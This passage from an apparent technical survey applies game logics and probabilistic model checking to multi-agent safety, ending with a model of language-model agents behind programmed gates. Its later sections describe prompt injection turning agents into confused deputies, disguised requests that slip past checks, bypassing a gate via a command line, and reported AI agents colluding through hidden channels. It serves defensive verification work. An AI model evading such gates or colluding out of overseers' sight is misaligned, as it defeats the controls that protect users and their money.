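Brenguier and colleagues give an example in which an undesirable scheduler counts as a solution to rational synthesis. The scheduler receives requests for two tasks that it can't run at the same time. It must run the first task within three rounds of a request and the second exactly three rounds after a request. The environment must request each task infinitely often, but never repeat a request that is still pending. One pair of strategies fixes an exact timetable for requests and grants, and if either side departs from it, both switch to sabotaging each other. This pair solves the cooperative form of rational synthesis, and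 the scheduler's half solves the non-cooperative form. Nobody would want an operating system that stopped scheduling tasks because a device driver made a legitimate request at an unexpected time.

The alternative, assume-admissible synthesis, assumes only that agents avoid dominated strategies, in the same sense as in best-effort synthesis. Game theorists call a strategy admissible if no other strategy dominates it. Each agent needs an admissible strategy that achieves its goal against all admissible strategies of the others. In the scheduler example, the environment's admissible strategies are those that wait for each grant and then eventually make a new request. The scheduler can handle all of them without agreeing on a timetable.

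This works well in the running example if all three agents want to reach done. The writer's admissible strategies all filter, because holding a clean request could waste the only one the reviewer would have approved, and approving a poisoned one could cause a breach. The same is true of the reviewer. Any admissible strategy for x must eventually submit a clean request if its poisoned ones fail, because a strategy that never does so can never succeed. The three agents therefore reach done whichever admissible strategies they choose, and they avoid both the stalemate and the breach without having to agree on anything.

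The argument assumes that strategies depend only on the states so far. If the reviewer could also see how the writer had voted, the reviewer might approve a later request only after an unusual vote. The writer would then have a conceivable reason to cast that vote, and more strategies would be admissible.

In general, agents can choose their strategies independently, because any combination of strategies that meet the assume-admissible condition works. The original article covers games in which agents take turns, and *Admissibility in Concurrent Games* (2017) extends the method to simultaneous moves. For turn-based games, finding a solution is PSPACE-complete if goals depend on which states recur forever, and takes polynomial time if each agent only wants to visit certain states infinitely often. These bounds are lower than those for Nash equilibrium partly because the goals are simpler than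 arbitrary LTL formulas.

### Wrong goals, mistakes and collusion

All of these methods require the specifier to know what the agents want. If x wants a breach instead of done, the core of the running example changes completely and now includes the profile in which w and r approve everything and x poisons everything. The controllers fail, but they have no beneficial deviation, because they can't guarantee done against x.

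This result also shows a problem with the controllers' goal, "done without a breach". A breach and a harmless stalemate both count equally as failures, so a controller that can't get done has no reason to prevent a breach. Real controllers would strongly prefer the stalemate. Payoffs can express that preference, but the specifier then has to choose numbers, and the core may be empty.

Agents also have to pursue their goals competently. A program with a bug may play a dominated strategy, and whether language-model agents negotiate rationally is an empirical question that a later section discusses. Admissibility requires less of agents than equilibrium does, since an agent only has to avoid dominated strategies and needn't predict what the others will do. But even a perfectly rational agent is unpredictable when its choices no longer affect whether it succeeds, as with the attacker who can't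 cause a breach.

Collusion is a separate problem, because Nash equilibrium considers only one deviator at a time. Suppose the reviewer wants done without a breach, while the writer and x both secretly want a breach. Take this profile:

- The reviewer approves everything.
- The writer filters.
- x submits a clean request.

Under this strategy profile, play reaches done. If only x changes its strategy and poisons the request, the writer holds it. If only the writer changes its strategy, it receives no poisoned request. The profile is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but if the writer and x change strategies together, they cause a breach in two steps.

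A strong Nash equilibrium rules out this kind of deviation. It requires that no group of agents can all do better by changing their strategies while everyone else's stay fixed. The different notions disagree about this profile:

| Notion | What can happen | Is the profile stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | One agent deviates and the others don't respond | Yes |
| Strong Nash equilibrium | A group deviates and the others don't respond | No |
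| Core | A group deviates and the others may respond in any way | Yes |
| Strong core | A group deviates and the others respond only in ways that keep the original winners winning | No |

The profile is in the core because the reviewer could respond by holding the poisoned request. But a reviewer that is a program that approves everything won't hold it, and the breach happens before anyone can replace the program. Strong Nash equilibrium, which rejects the profile, is the better test when the other agents can't react in time. The strong core also rejects the profile, but for a dubious reason. Once x submits only poisoned requests, no response lets the reviewer achieve done, so the definition doesn't count holding as a credible response.

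Assume-admissible solutions offer some protection against groups. Brenguier and colleagues prove that if any set of agents switches to other admissible strategies, the remaining agents still achieve their goals. But an agent that gives up its own goal to help another may well play a dominated strategy, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Relying on rationality for safety is therefore risky when a worst-case guarantee is available. In the collusion example, ⟨⟨r⟩⟩G ¬breach is true whatever the writer and x want, because the reviewer can prevent a breach by filtering requests instead of approving everything. Clean requests can still go through. The specifier then needs assumptions about goals only to show that requests will eventually be completed, and if those assumptions are wrong, requests are delayed but no breach occurs.

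## Guarantees with probabilities, costs and limited resources

An ATL guarantee is false if even one possible outcome is bad, however unlikely. This is a problem for real controllers, because almost any check is occasionally wrong. Probabilistic versions of ATL specify the probability with which a coalition can achieve its goal, and related logics limit the resources it may use to do so.

### Adding a probability to the formula

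In a probabilistic model, a combination of moves gives each possible next state a probability, rather than fixing a single next state. Strategies may be random too, as in "approve with probability 0.3". Once every agent has a strategy, the run is a random process, and any temporal formula has a probability of being true.

Probabilistic ATL (PATL) puts a threshold on that probability. The formula

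⟨⟨A⟩⟩P≥p[γ]

is true if A has strategies under which γ holds with probability at least p, whatever strategies the outsiders use. An extension called rPATL adds rewards, which are numbers attached to states and can equally stand for costs. Kwiatkowska, Parker and Wiltsche (2017), in *PRISM-games*, illustrate it with three robots on a grid:

- ⟨⟨robot₁⟩⟩P≥0.75[¬hazard₁ U^≤10 goal₁]: robot 1 can reach its goal within 10 steps, without entering a hazard first, with probability at least 0.75.
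- ⟨⟨robot₁⟩⟩R^time≤10[F goal₁]: robot 1 can keep the expected time to its goal to at most 10.

For the reward formula, the specifier has to choose whether a run in which the robot never arrives counts as zero, infinity, or the reward accumulated along the way. Infinity is the natural choice for a completion time, since otherwise a robot could achieve a low expected time by never arriving. The specifier can also ask for the best achievable probability, written P_max=?, without naming a threshold.

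In the matching game from earlier, player 1 wants both moves to agree, and neither player can guarantee anything with a fixed choice. If player 1 instead picks each move with probability ½, the moves agree with probability ½ whatever player 2 does. Player 2 can also hold player 1 to ½ by randomizing in the same way. The players outside the coalition may still know its strategy, but they don't know which move it will randomly pick.

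### The running example with an imperfect check

Suppose the reviewer always approves, and the writer relies on an automatic check that passes every clean request and misses 5% of poisoned ones. A clean request then leads to done, while a poisoned one leads to breach with probability 0.05 and back to wait with probability 0.95. Both controllers' plans are now fixed, so only x has a choice.

If x poisons 10% of its requests at random, each round ends in done with probability 0.9 and in breach with probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Otherwise play returns to wait and the round repeats. Done is therefore reached with probability 0.9/0.905, or about 0.994. Other shares give very different results:

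| Share of requests that x poisons | Probability of done | Probability of breach |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.994 | 0.006 |
| 50% | 0.952 | 0.048 |
| 90% | 0.690 | 0.310 |
| 99% | 0.168 | 0.832 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

The rows differ only in what they assume about x, and the check is equally good in all of them. If x poisons everything, a breach is more likely than not after 14 requests, has a probability of 99.4% after 100, and is certain in the long run. Without an assumption about x, the last row applies, so the probability of done that these two plans guarantee is 0.

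The earlier strong fairness assumption was enough when the controllers never made mistakes, but it no longer helps. A fair x may submit a thousand poisoned requests before its first clean one, and the chance that the check catches all of them is about 5 in 10²³.

Some weaker guarantees hold against every x. In each state other than breach, the next state is safe with probability at least 0.95. Even if x tries to cause a breach as soon as possible, it needs 20 requests on average, which rPATL can express by giving each request a reward of 1. A report that the system is "95% safe" could mean the one-step guarantee, which can hold even when a breach is certain in the long run. The writer can still guarantee G ¬breach with probability 1 by ignoring the check and holding everything.

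### Computing the probability

The ATL algorithm works backwards from the goal and collects states. The probabilistic version works backwards too, but it gives each state a number. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩P_max=?[F φ], states where φ is true get the value 1 and keep it, and all others start at 0. In a turn-based game, each further round recomputes the others:

vₖ(s) = max over moves a of Σₜ P(s, a, t) × vₖ₋₁(t), if a member of A chooses in s

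vₖ(s) = min over moves a of Σₜ P(s, a, t) × vₖ₋₁(t), if an outsider chooses in s

Here P(s, a, t) is the probability that move a leads from s to t, and vₖ(s) is the probability with which A can reach φ within k steps. Simultaneous moves require more computation, because the algorithm must solve a small game like the matching game for every state in each round (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022, *Symbolic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Turn-based Stochastic Games*).

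In the example, x's best chance of causing a breach can be calculated in rounds. The state breach starts with the value 1. The first round gives the state bad the value 0.05, and the second gives the state wait the same value, because x can choose to go from wait to bad. In the third round, the value of bad rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975. The values keep rising towards 1 but never reach it, so whoever runs the calculation has to decide when to stop.

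A common rule is to stop when the values hardly change, which can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose the check misses one poisoned request in a million, and the tool stops when no value changes by more than one part in a million. It stops when the computed probability of breach is near one half, although the true value is 1. Searching the game's graph before doing any arithmetic solves the problem in this case, because the search finds the states whose value is exactly 0 or 1. Values strictly between 0 and 1 need a more careful stopping rule.

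For turn-based games, deciding whether the value meets a threshold is in NP ∩ coNP, so yes and no answers both have short proofs, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. The number of agents doesn't matter in itself, because the coalition and the outsiders each act as a single player.

### PRISM-games and its case studies

The main tool is PRISM-games, which researchers have developed since 2012 as an extension of the probabilistic model checker PRISM. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report these times from 2017 on a PC with 32 GB of memory:

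| Case study | Players | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team formation | 5 | 907,993 | 11 seconds |
| Futures market investor | 2 | 2,931,643 | 821 seconds |
| Household energy | 5 | 743,904 | 62 seconds |
| Household energy | 7 | 6,241,312 | 1,055 seconds |

The reported growth in time is roughly linear in the number of states, but it is steeper for the energy model, where 8.4 times as many states take 17 times as long. The limit in these tests was about six million states. The tool builds the entire game before checking it. A later version added support for games with simultaneous moves, and *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) describes the same approach for those games.

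The household energy study is the best argument for the method. In the protocol, a household runs an appliance if electricity is cheap enough, and otherwise only with an agreed probability. The analysis exposed a weakness in the protocol, which the researchers corrected by discouraging uncooperative behaviour. Testing only with households that follow the protocol would probably not have revealed the weakness.

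PRISM's *Case Studies* page lists turn-based game models of aircraft power distribution, urban driving, attacks that flood a name server with traffic, and robots moving among people. In such games, modellers often have agents take turns even though the real agents act at the same time. This can let an agent see others' moves that it would not see in reality.

### Checking a rocket flight

*Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues, 2025) applies PATL to Perun, a rocket that the Polish company SpaceForest is developing to carry experiments to an altitude of 150 km. A state records the time, velocity, position and orientation. It counts as good if the rocket is close enough to its planned trajectory, for example within the equivalent of about 500 metres. The actions are to continue or to disengage the engine.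 The researchers estimated transition probabilities from how often each transition occurred in test flights and in a simulator with randomised weather.

They built three models. Model A has no probabilities, Model B has them, and Model C also limits the rocket to sensor readings rounded to whole numbers. They checked each at four time steps, which gave between 1,102 and 11,210 states. All three properties were true in Model A at every time step. These are the results for Model B at a threshold of 0.5:

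| Property | 1 s | 0.5 s | 0.2 s | 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rocket eventually finishes in a good state | true | false | false | no answer in 4 hours |
| Whenever it has disengaged, it is in a good state | true | false | true | false |
| It finishes either in a good state or disengaged | true | true | true | true |

At a confidence threshold of 0.9, only the last property was true in Model B, and none was true in Model C. The article concludes that models without probabilities can hide problems that appear at high thresholds.

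The second row worries me more because the answer changes each time the time step gets finer, and an engineer who tried only one time step would not have seen this. A result like this should at least hold across several time steps before anyone relies on it.

Two results are also hard to reconcile with the model's definition. A strategy that succeeds in every outcome succeeds with probability 1. So if A and B have the same transitions, "finishes in a good state" cannot be guaranteed in A and fail a threshold of 0.5 in B, unless the rocket controls the weather in Model A. The second property fails at a threshold of 0.9, even though a rocket that never disengages satisfies it automatically.

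The definition has one set of actions and no opponent, so it describes a Markov decision process, or single-player game. When the player sees everything, as in Model B, the basic probability problems can be solved in polynomial time. The timeouts may therefore be due more to the STV model checker, which was built to search for strategies under partial views, than to the problem itself. The study shows that flight data can supply the numbers for a PATL model, but it doesn't test guarantees against other agents, which are what PATL adds to older probabilistic logics.

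### Long-run averages

Costs raise a different question, since a coalition may be able to reach a goal only by spending more than it has. Najib's logic, from August 2026, attaches a condition on long-run averages to the coalition quantifier of ATL\*. The models have no chance in them, and the condition must hold in every outcome. In

⟨⟨A⟩⟩_{mp₁ ≥ q} γ

the coalition needs a single strategy that ensures γ and also keeps the average reward per step, over the whole infinite run, at q or above. One can treat costs as negative rewards, and join several conditions with "and".

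Checking the two requirements separately is not enough, as with safety and completion in the running example. Najib's proof uses one agent that chooses between two final states, one safe but unpaid and the other paid but unsafe. This agent would pass each check separately, even though neither state meets both requirements.

His main example has two robots that carry pallets from a left and a right loading bay. They must both go to the same bay, and other traffic may block the aisle, though never twice in a row. A delivery adds 4 to the score of the production line it serves, and each delay subtracts 1 from the scores of both lines. The robots must serve both lines infinitely often and give each an average score of at least q per step. If the traffic blocks every first attempt, alternating between the bays gives a cycle of six steps in which each line gains 4 and loses 2. Each line therefore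 averages ⅓ per step, and no strategy can guarantee both lines a higher average. The robots need one bit of memory to record which bay they served last.

A long-run average is a weak safety guarantee because no finite part of the run affects it. A system could take heavy losses in its first thousand steps and still meet every long-run target. Najib shows that if the coalition has finite memory and only one average to maintain, keeping that average at zero or above is equivalent to having some starting reserve that never runs out. But the mean-payoff formula doesn't specify how large the reserve must be.

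### Budgets that run out

Resource-bounded versions of ATL set the reserve explicitly. Aruta and colleagues developed one for natural strategies, the short rule lists described earlier. Every action has a cost, and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^≤k_≤b φ requires a strategy of complexity at most k whose actions cost at most b in total. The budget cannot be refilled. In their example, a drone with 5 units of energy helps a carrier reach a rescue zone without letting a pursuer come too close. Propositions in this logic also have degrees of truth between 0 and 1, so a coalition can achieve its goal to degree 0.7, for example.

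A budget like this suits tasks that end, but it can be inadequate for endless ones. Suppose the writer in the running example can't tell whether a request is poisoned unless it pays 1 unit for a perfect inspection, and the reviewer approves everything. The goal is still to never allow a breach, and to complete a request if clean ones keep coming. No finite budget is enough, because x can poison every request that the writer inspects and submit clean ones once the budget runs out.

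A writer that inspects every tenth request on a fixed schedule can be defeated even if it has an unlimited budget, because x can poison exactly those requests. If the writer instead inspects each request with probability 1/10 and holds the rest, it never causes a breach, and if clean requests keep coming, it approves one with probability 1. This uses an average of a tenth of a unit of budget per request. It works only if x can't tell in advance which requests the writer will inspect.

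| Guarantee | Cost of checking |
|---|---|
| Budget and natural strategies, with k and b fixed | Polynomial |
| The same, with k and b part of the input | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| One average, one coalition and one temporal operator | In NP ∩ coNP |
| One average, any ATL\* goal | Doubly exponential |
| Several averages, any ATL\* goal, finite memory | Doubly exponential |
| Several averages, any ATL\* goal, perfect recall | Open |

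Adding one average to ATL\* therefore doesn't raise its complexity class, but a strategy may need infinite memory to achieve the best possible average exactly. Finite memory is enough for any lower target, though the amount can grow in proportion to the target's denominator, so one more decimal place may require ten times as much memory.

More flexible winning conditions can make the problem undecidable. *Stochastic Games with Disjunctions of Multiple Objectives* (Winkler and Weininger, 2021) cites a 2015 proof by Yaron Velner, *Robust Multidimensional Mean-Payoff Games are Undecidable*. In those games the winning condition can combine several averages with "or" as well as "and", which Najib's logic doesn't allow. Budgets can also lead to undecidability. A budget that only shrinks adds finitely many cases to check, but one that agents can refill without limit acts as a counter. Two such counters,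 with a way to test whether each is empty, can simulate any computer program.

### Where the probabilities come from

All of these algorithms need a model whose probabilities are already specified. If an agent is a trained policy that takes the model's state as input and returns a distribution over moves, the probabilities can be taken directly from that distribution. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (2025) addresses agents of this kind, which PRISM and the model checker Storm could not previously verify. A language model takes text as input, and a single state of the model being checked may correspond to an unlimited number of texts, so the language model's error rates have to come from tests or from observing it run.

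Tests can only narrow a failure probability to a range. If the writer's check missed 10 of 200 poisoned requests, the best estimate is 5%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 9%. He and Parker (2026), in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, let the modeller enter such intervals directly. An extra player, called nature, then picks the values within them that are worst for the coalition. The method is implemented in PRISM-games, and for games between two opposed sides it takes about as long as checking with exact probabilities.

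In the running example, nature would pick 9%. If x poisons a tenth of its requests, the probability of done falls from 0.994 to 0.990, a small loss compared with what happened when x changed its behaviour.

The interval must not include zero unless the failure is impossible. He and Parker require this for technical reasons, but it also matters in the example. If x poisons everything, a miss rate of exactly zero means a breach never happens, while any fixed rate above zero makes one certain eventually. No finite number of tests can distinguish the two cases. Guarantees about a fixed number of requests are much less sensitive to this difference, so they are usually the better choice when the probabilities are estimates.

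### When the outsider chooses the failures

Intervals deal with having too little data. They don't deal with an outsider who selects its requests because they get past the check.

The 5% is an average over the poisoned requests in the test set. Suppose 95% of those were ordinary and the check catches all of them, while the other 5% used a disguise that it always misses. The measured miss rate is 5%, and a larger test of the same kind would give about the same result. But an attacker who knows the disguise causes a breach with its first request. An attacker who doesn't know it can try variations, learn from each rejection, and reuse whichever one works on every similar system.

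The mistake is in the model, which treats a choice x makes as random. The correct model gives x two poisoning moves, an ordinary one with a miss rate of 0 and a disguised one with a miss rate of 1.

For the same reason, a second check may add less than it seems to. If the reviewer also misses 5% of poisoned requests and the errors are independent, only 0.25% get past both. But if both agents run on the same language model, the same disguise may well fool both, and x will choose that disguise.

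The 95% guarantee per step holds against every x only if the miss rate is at most 5% for each request that x could submit. Past inputs can't establish this, because they leave out requests nobody has thought of yet. Hiring people to attack the check is more informative, but it gives only a lower bound on the worst miss rate, and the guarantee needs an upper bound. If the attackers find a request that gets past the check 60% of the time, the worst rate is at least 60%, but finding nothing doesn't put any upper limit on it.

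Probabilities are safest for events that no agent controls, such as a lost message or a hardware fault, and for the coalition's own coin flips. For other events, the modeller can give x a separate move for each kind of request that the check might treat differently. If nobody can list those kinds, the cautious choice is to let x decide whether the check fails. Under that assumption, a writer that trusts its check guarantees nothing against x, and its only safe option is to hold.

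## Modelling a deployment of language-model agents as a game

As with the writer's fallible check, nobody can list in advance the texts that will mislead a language model. But a deployed model acts only through its harness, the ordinary software that passes its messages and controls which tools it can call. The harness limits what the model can do, whatever text it produces, and a game structure can describe those limits.

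### From the harness to a game structure

The running example is a payments assistant. The outside agent x is anyone who can email it. The writer w is a language model that reads each email and decides whether to call the payment tool. The reviewer r is a check inside the harness. A payment goes out only if w calls the tool and r allows the call.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal model in which a state contains each agent's context (the text it has received and produced so far), the tool calls and messages the agents have just issued, and their replies to users. The contexts keep growing, so the model has no fixed finite set of states. To use ATL, the modeller has to discard the text and keep the facts the harness acts on.

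*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) describes some of these facts: the status of each subtask, from its creation to its completion or failure, and a registry of the agents and tools currently available. A model for security would also record whether each agent has read untrusted text. The resulting state space can be small. For example, four subtasks with six possible statuses each, and three agents with one yes-or-no record each, give 6⁴ × 2³ = 10,368 states.

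An agent's tool calls and its messages to other agents become its moves. User queries, tool results and retrieved documents become moves of x wherever an attacker could have written the content. Since the arguments of a call can be any text, the modeller groups calls by what the harness and the tools do with them. For example, "pay a known supplier less than €500" and "pay anyone else" might be two moves. Output that the harness can't parse is also a move, usually equivalent to making no call. In the model of Ji and colleagues, an agent can issue several calls at once and each set of calls is a separate move, so five kinds of call give 2⁵ = 32 moves.

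Timing also matters, because a gate receives a call before allowing or blocking it. The framework of Aminof and colleagues handles this by dividing each round into stages, with groups taking turns and agents in the same group moving in parallel. Alur and colleagues also define games in which a scheduler picks the agent that moves next. If the order depends on network delays that an attacker might influence, the scheduler should be modelled as an agent outside the coalition.

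| Part of the deployment | Role in the game | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask statuses, permissions, registry | State | – |
| Language-model agent | Player whose moves are tool calls and messages | Outsider |
| Programmed gate | Player whose moves are "allow" and "block" | Coalition |
| Authors of emails, web pages and retrieved documents | One player, x | Outsider |
| Order of execution | Scheduler | Outsider, unless code fixes it |

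The boxes in an architecture diagram don't always match the players in the game. Allegrini and colleagues describe a "host agent" that takes the user's request, splits it into subtasks and hands these to other agents and tools. They call it both a controller and a monitor, but it contains a language model that interprets the request. The host should therefore be two players, one for the language model and one for the programmed parts.

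The split changes what one can require. One of their properties is that every user request eventually gets a response, which in the notation used here is

∀G(request → ∀F response)

This is false if the host may have to wait for a language model that never finishes. The coalition version, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(request → ⟨⟨harness⟩⟩F response), is true if the harness (the programmed part) can stop waiting and return an error message.

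### Why the language model belongs outside the coalition

The formula ⟨⟨w⟩⟩G ¬breach stays true when w is a language model, because w can prevent a breach by never calling the payment tool. It would also be true of a model that pays every invoice it receives. Almost any language model can refrain from acting, so a guarantee that relies on this ability provides no evidence about what the model will do.

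An agent should therefore be in the coalition only if software forces it to follow the strategy. Prompt instructions and training aren't enough, because they leave the agent's other moves available. If a filter blocks some of a language model's calls, the filter is the coalition member, and the model is an outsider with fewer effective moves.

This leads to two checks. The first, ⟨⟨r⟩⟩G ¬breach, establishes that a gate could prevent a breach and yields a strategy for doing so. Alur and colleagues point out that checking such a formula for a controller amounts to synthesising the controller. For the second check, once someone has programmed the gate, the modeller deletes every move that its code never makes and checks ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬breach on what remains. In the example, a gate that approves in clean and holds in bad leaves 8 of the 12 transitions, none of which leads into breach. The second result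 no longer depends on anyone choosing well, but it does depend on the code matching the strategy.

*Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) contrasts static verification, which usually checks whether strategies exist, with runtime verification, which checks the actual run. A monitor that reads the payment log can prove that w made a forbidden payment, but only after the money has gone. Preventing a breach requires a gate, which is software that examines each call before the tool runs and can stop it.

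### What is left of the example

If r is a programmed gate and w is a language model outside the coalition, ⟨⟨r⟩⟩G ¬breach still holds, but completing requests is harder. When both controllers were in the coalition, it was enough for the writer to recognise poisoned requests while a blind reviewer approved everything. That plan now makes safety depend on the language model.

| Who can tell the requests apart | Who is held to a strategy | Can they prevent breach? | Does a request go through if clean ones keep coming? |
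|---|---|---|---|
| w only | w and r | Yes | Yes |
| w only | r only | Yes, but only by holding everything | No |
| r | r only | Yes | Yes, if w approves a clean one |

So reaching done requires a gate that recognises clean requests, which is a matter of design, and a writer that approves them, which is an assumption about w. The fairness constraints from earlier can express this assumption. If x is strongly fair about submitting clean requests and w is strongly fair about approving them, r can guarantee both G ¬breach and F done by filtering. If the assumption about w is false, the payments wait, but nothing poisoned gets through.

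A gate made of ordinary code can rarely check directly whether a request is poisoned. It can usually check only the payee, the amount and perhaps where the information came from, and it must treat requests that match on all of these alike. Since w may approve anything, the gate must hold every request that a poisoned one could match. It can therefore achieve both safety and completion only if x eventually sends a clean request that no poisoned one could match.

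Whether such a group exists depends on what "poisoned" means. If it means "pays an account that is not on the approved list", code can recognise it exactly. Ji and colleagues use a much broader notion, privilege escalation, which covers any action outside the minimal set that the user's task requires. They acknowledge that this set is often unknown in advance, so their defence enforces something that code can check. It attaches security labels to each agent, tool and database, traces how information reached a tool call, then blocks the call, allows it or asks the user. A guarantee proved for such a gate concerns the labels, so someone still has to argue that a permitted flow of information can't carry a harmful request.

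If a gate requires the user's approval, the user becomes a player in the game, and if people approve whatever they are shown, that player belongs outside the coalition. The same applies to a second language model whose verdict the gate relies on, because nothing guarantees that the verdict is right, even though the harness can ensure that the model is consulted.

### When a verdict carries over to the real system

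The model leaves out nearly everything about the deployment, so a formula that is true in the model is useful only if it also holds in the deployment. For this, the model must not give the coalition moves that it lacks in reality or omit moves that outsiders have. The opposite errors don't undermine a true verdict, so a modeller may ignore some of the gate's abilities or let a language model do things that it would never do.

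Alur, Henzinger and colleagues (1998), in *Alternating Refinement Relations*, made this precise with a relation called alternating simulation. It compares two systems with a game in which a challenger tries to show that coalition A is weaker in the real system than in the model, while a defender tries to match each step. From a pair of corresponding states, one round goes as follows:

1. The challenger picks moves for A in the model.
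2. The defender picks moves for A in the real system.
3. The challenger picks the outsiders' reply in the real system.
4. The defender picks the outsiders' reply in the model, so that the same propositions are true in the two new states.

If the defender can continue forever, the real system simulates the model for A. Any ATL* formula whose only quantifier is ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, never negated, is then true in the real system if it is true in the model. The proof shows that for any strategies A has in the model, A has strategies in the real system whose outcomes each match an outcome in the model.

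The payments assistant fails this test if w can also start the payment program from a command line, bypassing the gate. In the state bad, the challenger has r hold and the defender copies it. The challenger then has w pay from the command line. The defender has no matching reply, because in the model a breach never follows when r holds, so the verdict on ⟨⟨r⟩⟩G ¬breach doesn't carry over to the deployment.

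Suppose instead that the gate lets calls through unexamined when it is overloaded. The challenger has r hold in the model, and the defender can't match this, because the real gate has no such move at that moment. Comparing lists of possible runs would miss this flaw, because the model already contains runs in which r approves a poisoned request. The overloaded gate adds no new runs, but it removes r's power to avoid those runs.

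Since a language model is outside the coalition, the game doesn't have to describe how it thinks. The model's list of moves only has to cover every effect its output can have. Writing such a list is feasible for a harness with a few narrow tools. For a command line or a web browser, it is safest to include everything the tool's permissions allow, but the guarantee may well be false as a result.

Alternating simulation can be checked in polynomial time if both systems are finite and written out in full. Alternating trace containment, a weaker relation, takes exponential time to decide and preserves formulas with a single ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ in front and no nested quantifiers. In practice, one system will be a detailed model of the harness and the other a simplified version. No algorithm compares either model with the deployment itself, so somebody has to check the code and permissions for moves the model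 is missing. If the gate has only a partial view, the comparison must also account for what the gate can observe.

The result applies to one coalition at a time. Alur, Henzinger and colleagues prove that one system can simulate another for each of two coalitions but not for their union. Negated formulas also need a separate comparison. To transfer "w and x cannot force a breach" from the model to the real system, one has to show that the model simulates the real system for {w, x}. The rule of thumb is still that the model must give the suspects at least their real moves and the gate at most its real moves. But the order of the choices in the comparison is different, and passing one test doesn't imply passing the other.

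A false formula in the simplified model may mean only that the simplification was too coarse. *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (Belardinelli, Ferrando and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this case from formulas that are also false in the larger model. The method merges similar states and records which actions are certainly available ("must" actions) and which might be ("may" actions). A claim that a strategy exists is true if a strategy made of must actions works against everything that may happen, false if even the may actions don't suffice, and "undefined" otherwise. Both true and false results carry over to the larger model.

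Suppose the modeller merges clean and bad into one state, "request pending". The gate can certainly hold there, so ⟨⟨r⟩⟩G ¬breach is true. A claim that r can complete requests safely may be undefined, because the merged state doesn't record which requests are safe to approve, and the modeller then has to split the state again. Belardinelli and colleagues implemented the method as an extension of MCMAS, and on a scheduling problem it reduced the models enough to check cases that existing tools couldn't handle.

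### Agents turned by injected instructions

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a language model will read, in the hope that the model obeys them. From their formal model, Ji and colleagues derive five ways in which an attacker can get an agent to exceed its authority:

- a user's query;
- the result of a tool call;
- a document retrieved from a database;
- a message from another agent;
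- the actions of an untrusted agent that someone has installed.

An agent that is already an outsider can't be turned into anything worse, because the formula lets it make every move from the start. Injection is dangerous to a specification that trusts the agent, and the trust can be easy to overlook. In a smart-home scenario from the same article, a guest who may not open the front door tries to get the household's assistant to open it. A specifier might check

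¬⟨⟨guest⟩⟩F door_open

This is true as long as the assistant can refuse, even if it never does. The formula to check is ¬⟨⟨guest, assistant⟩⟩F door_open. Security researchers call an agent that lends its authority in this way a confused deputy. Allegrini and colleagues describe a version with two language-model agents, in which one lacks access to a sensitive tool and delegates an innocent-sounding task to the other, which has access.

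This suggests a rule for choosing the suspected coalition. The coalition starts with the attacker, then adds every language model that reads text the attacker can write, then every language model that reads text from those models, and so on until there are no more to add. If all the agents in a deployment share a workspace, the coalition includes all of them.

The rule is pessimistic about agents that nobody has attacked. Ji and colleagues assume that agents exceed their authority only when adversarial input prompts them to. A modeller who accepts this assumption can record in the state whether w has read untrusted text, and restrict its moves until it has. More formulas are then true, but they depend on a claim about the language model's behaviour that the harness doesn't enforce. *Capacity ATL* (2023) deals with a similar uncertainty. Each agent has a capacity that determines its available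 actions, and it need not reveal which one it has, as when a program runs one of several versions of a protocol without declaring it. The writer could have one capacity if it is honest and another if it has been compromised.

### Copies, hidden channels and unplanned coalitions

Some systems replace the gate with several language models that vote. Suppose three reviewers decide by majority, and the specifier assumes that at most one will be wrong. If all three are copies of one model, they share its blind spots, and an attacker who exploits one can make all three wrong at once. Copies outside the coalition need no special treatment in a worst-case analysis, which already allows for all outsiders erring together.

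Copies can also be less capable than the model suggests. The plan in which one controller filters and the other approves everything requires two different strategies, so two copies with the same instructions and the same view can't carry it out. A coalition formula doesn't account for this limit, but a Strategy Logic formula can require both agents to succeed using the same strategy.

Hidden channels can also turn separate agents into a coalition. Agents can exchange information through shared files, comments on a ticket or the timing of their calls, even if the harness gives them no way to send messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated agents for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated and acted jointly (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

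The effect of a hidden channel depends on the form of the guarantee. If r can enforce a property against everyone else, communication among the others doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the formula already accounts for collusion among them. The exceptions are channels that carry something the gate needs to keep secret, such as which requests it will inspect at random, and channels that do more than carry information, such as a shared file that another program will execute.

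Claims about what suspects can't do are much more fragile. Ji and colleagues describe a known attack on Android phones in which one app can read a user's email credentials but has no internet access, and another has internet access but can't read the credentials. Neither app can leak the credentials alone, so both pass a specification that checks each app separately, but they can leak them together.

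The usual approach is to check every coalition up to some size. With 20 agents there are 1,048,576 possible coalitions, but only 1,140 with exactly three members. Those 1,140 checks also cover smaller groups, because a coalition never loses abilities by gaining members. However, the size limit assumes that only a few agents will be compromised together. This is a poor assumption when many agents are copies of the same model, since a single injected text could compromise ten of them at once. It is then better to check each combination of compromised models. If the 20 agents run on three different language models, there are only eight combinations, including the one in which no model is compromised.

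As before, the specifier should first check all the suspects as one coalition. The longer search is useful only if that check fails. It then finds the smallest groups that can do harm, which helps the specifier decide which permissions to separate.

### Agents that join at run time

A concurrent game structure has a fixed list of agents, but a registry like the one Allegrini and colleagues describe lets agents and tools register and deregister while the system runs. A result for five agents may therefore not hold after a sixth registers.

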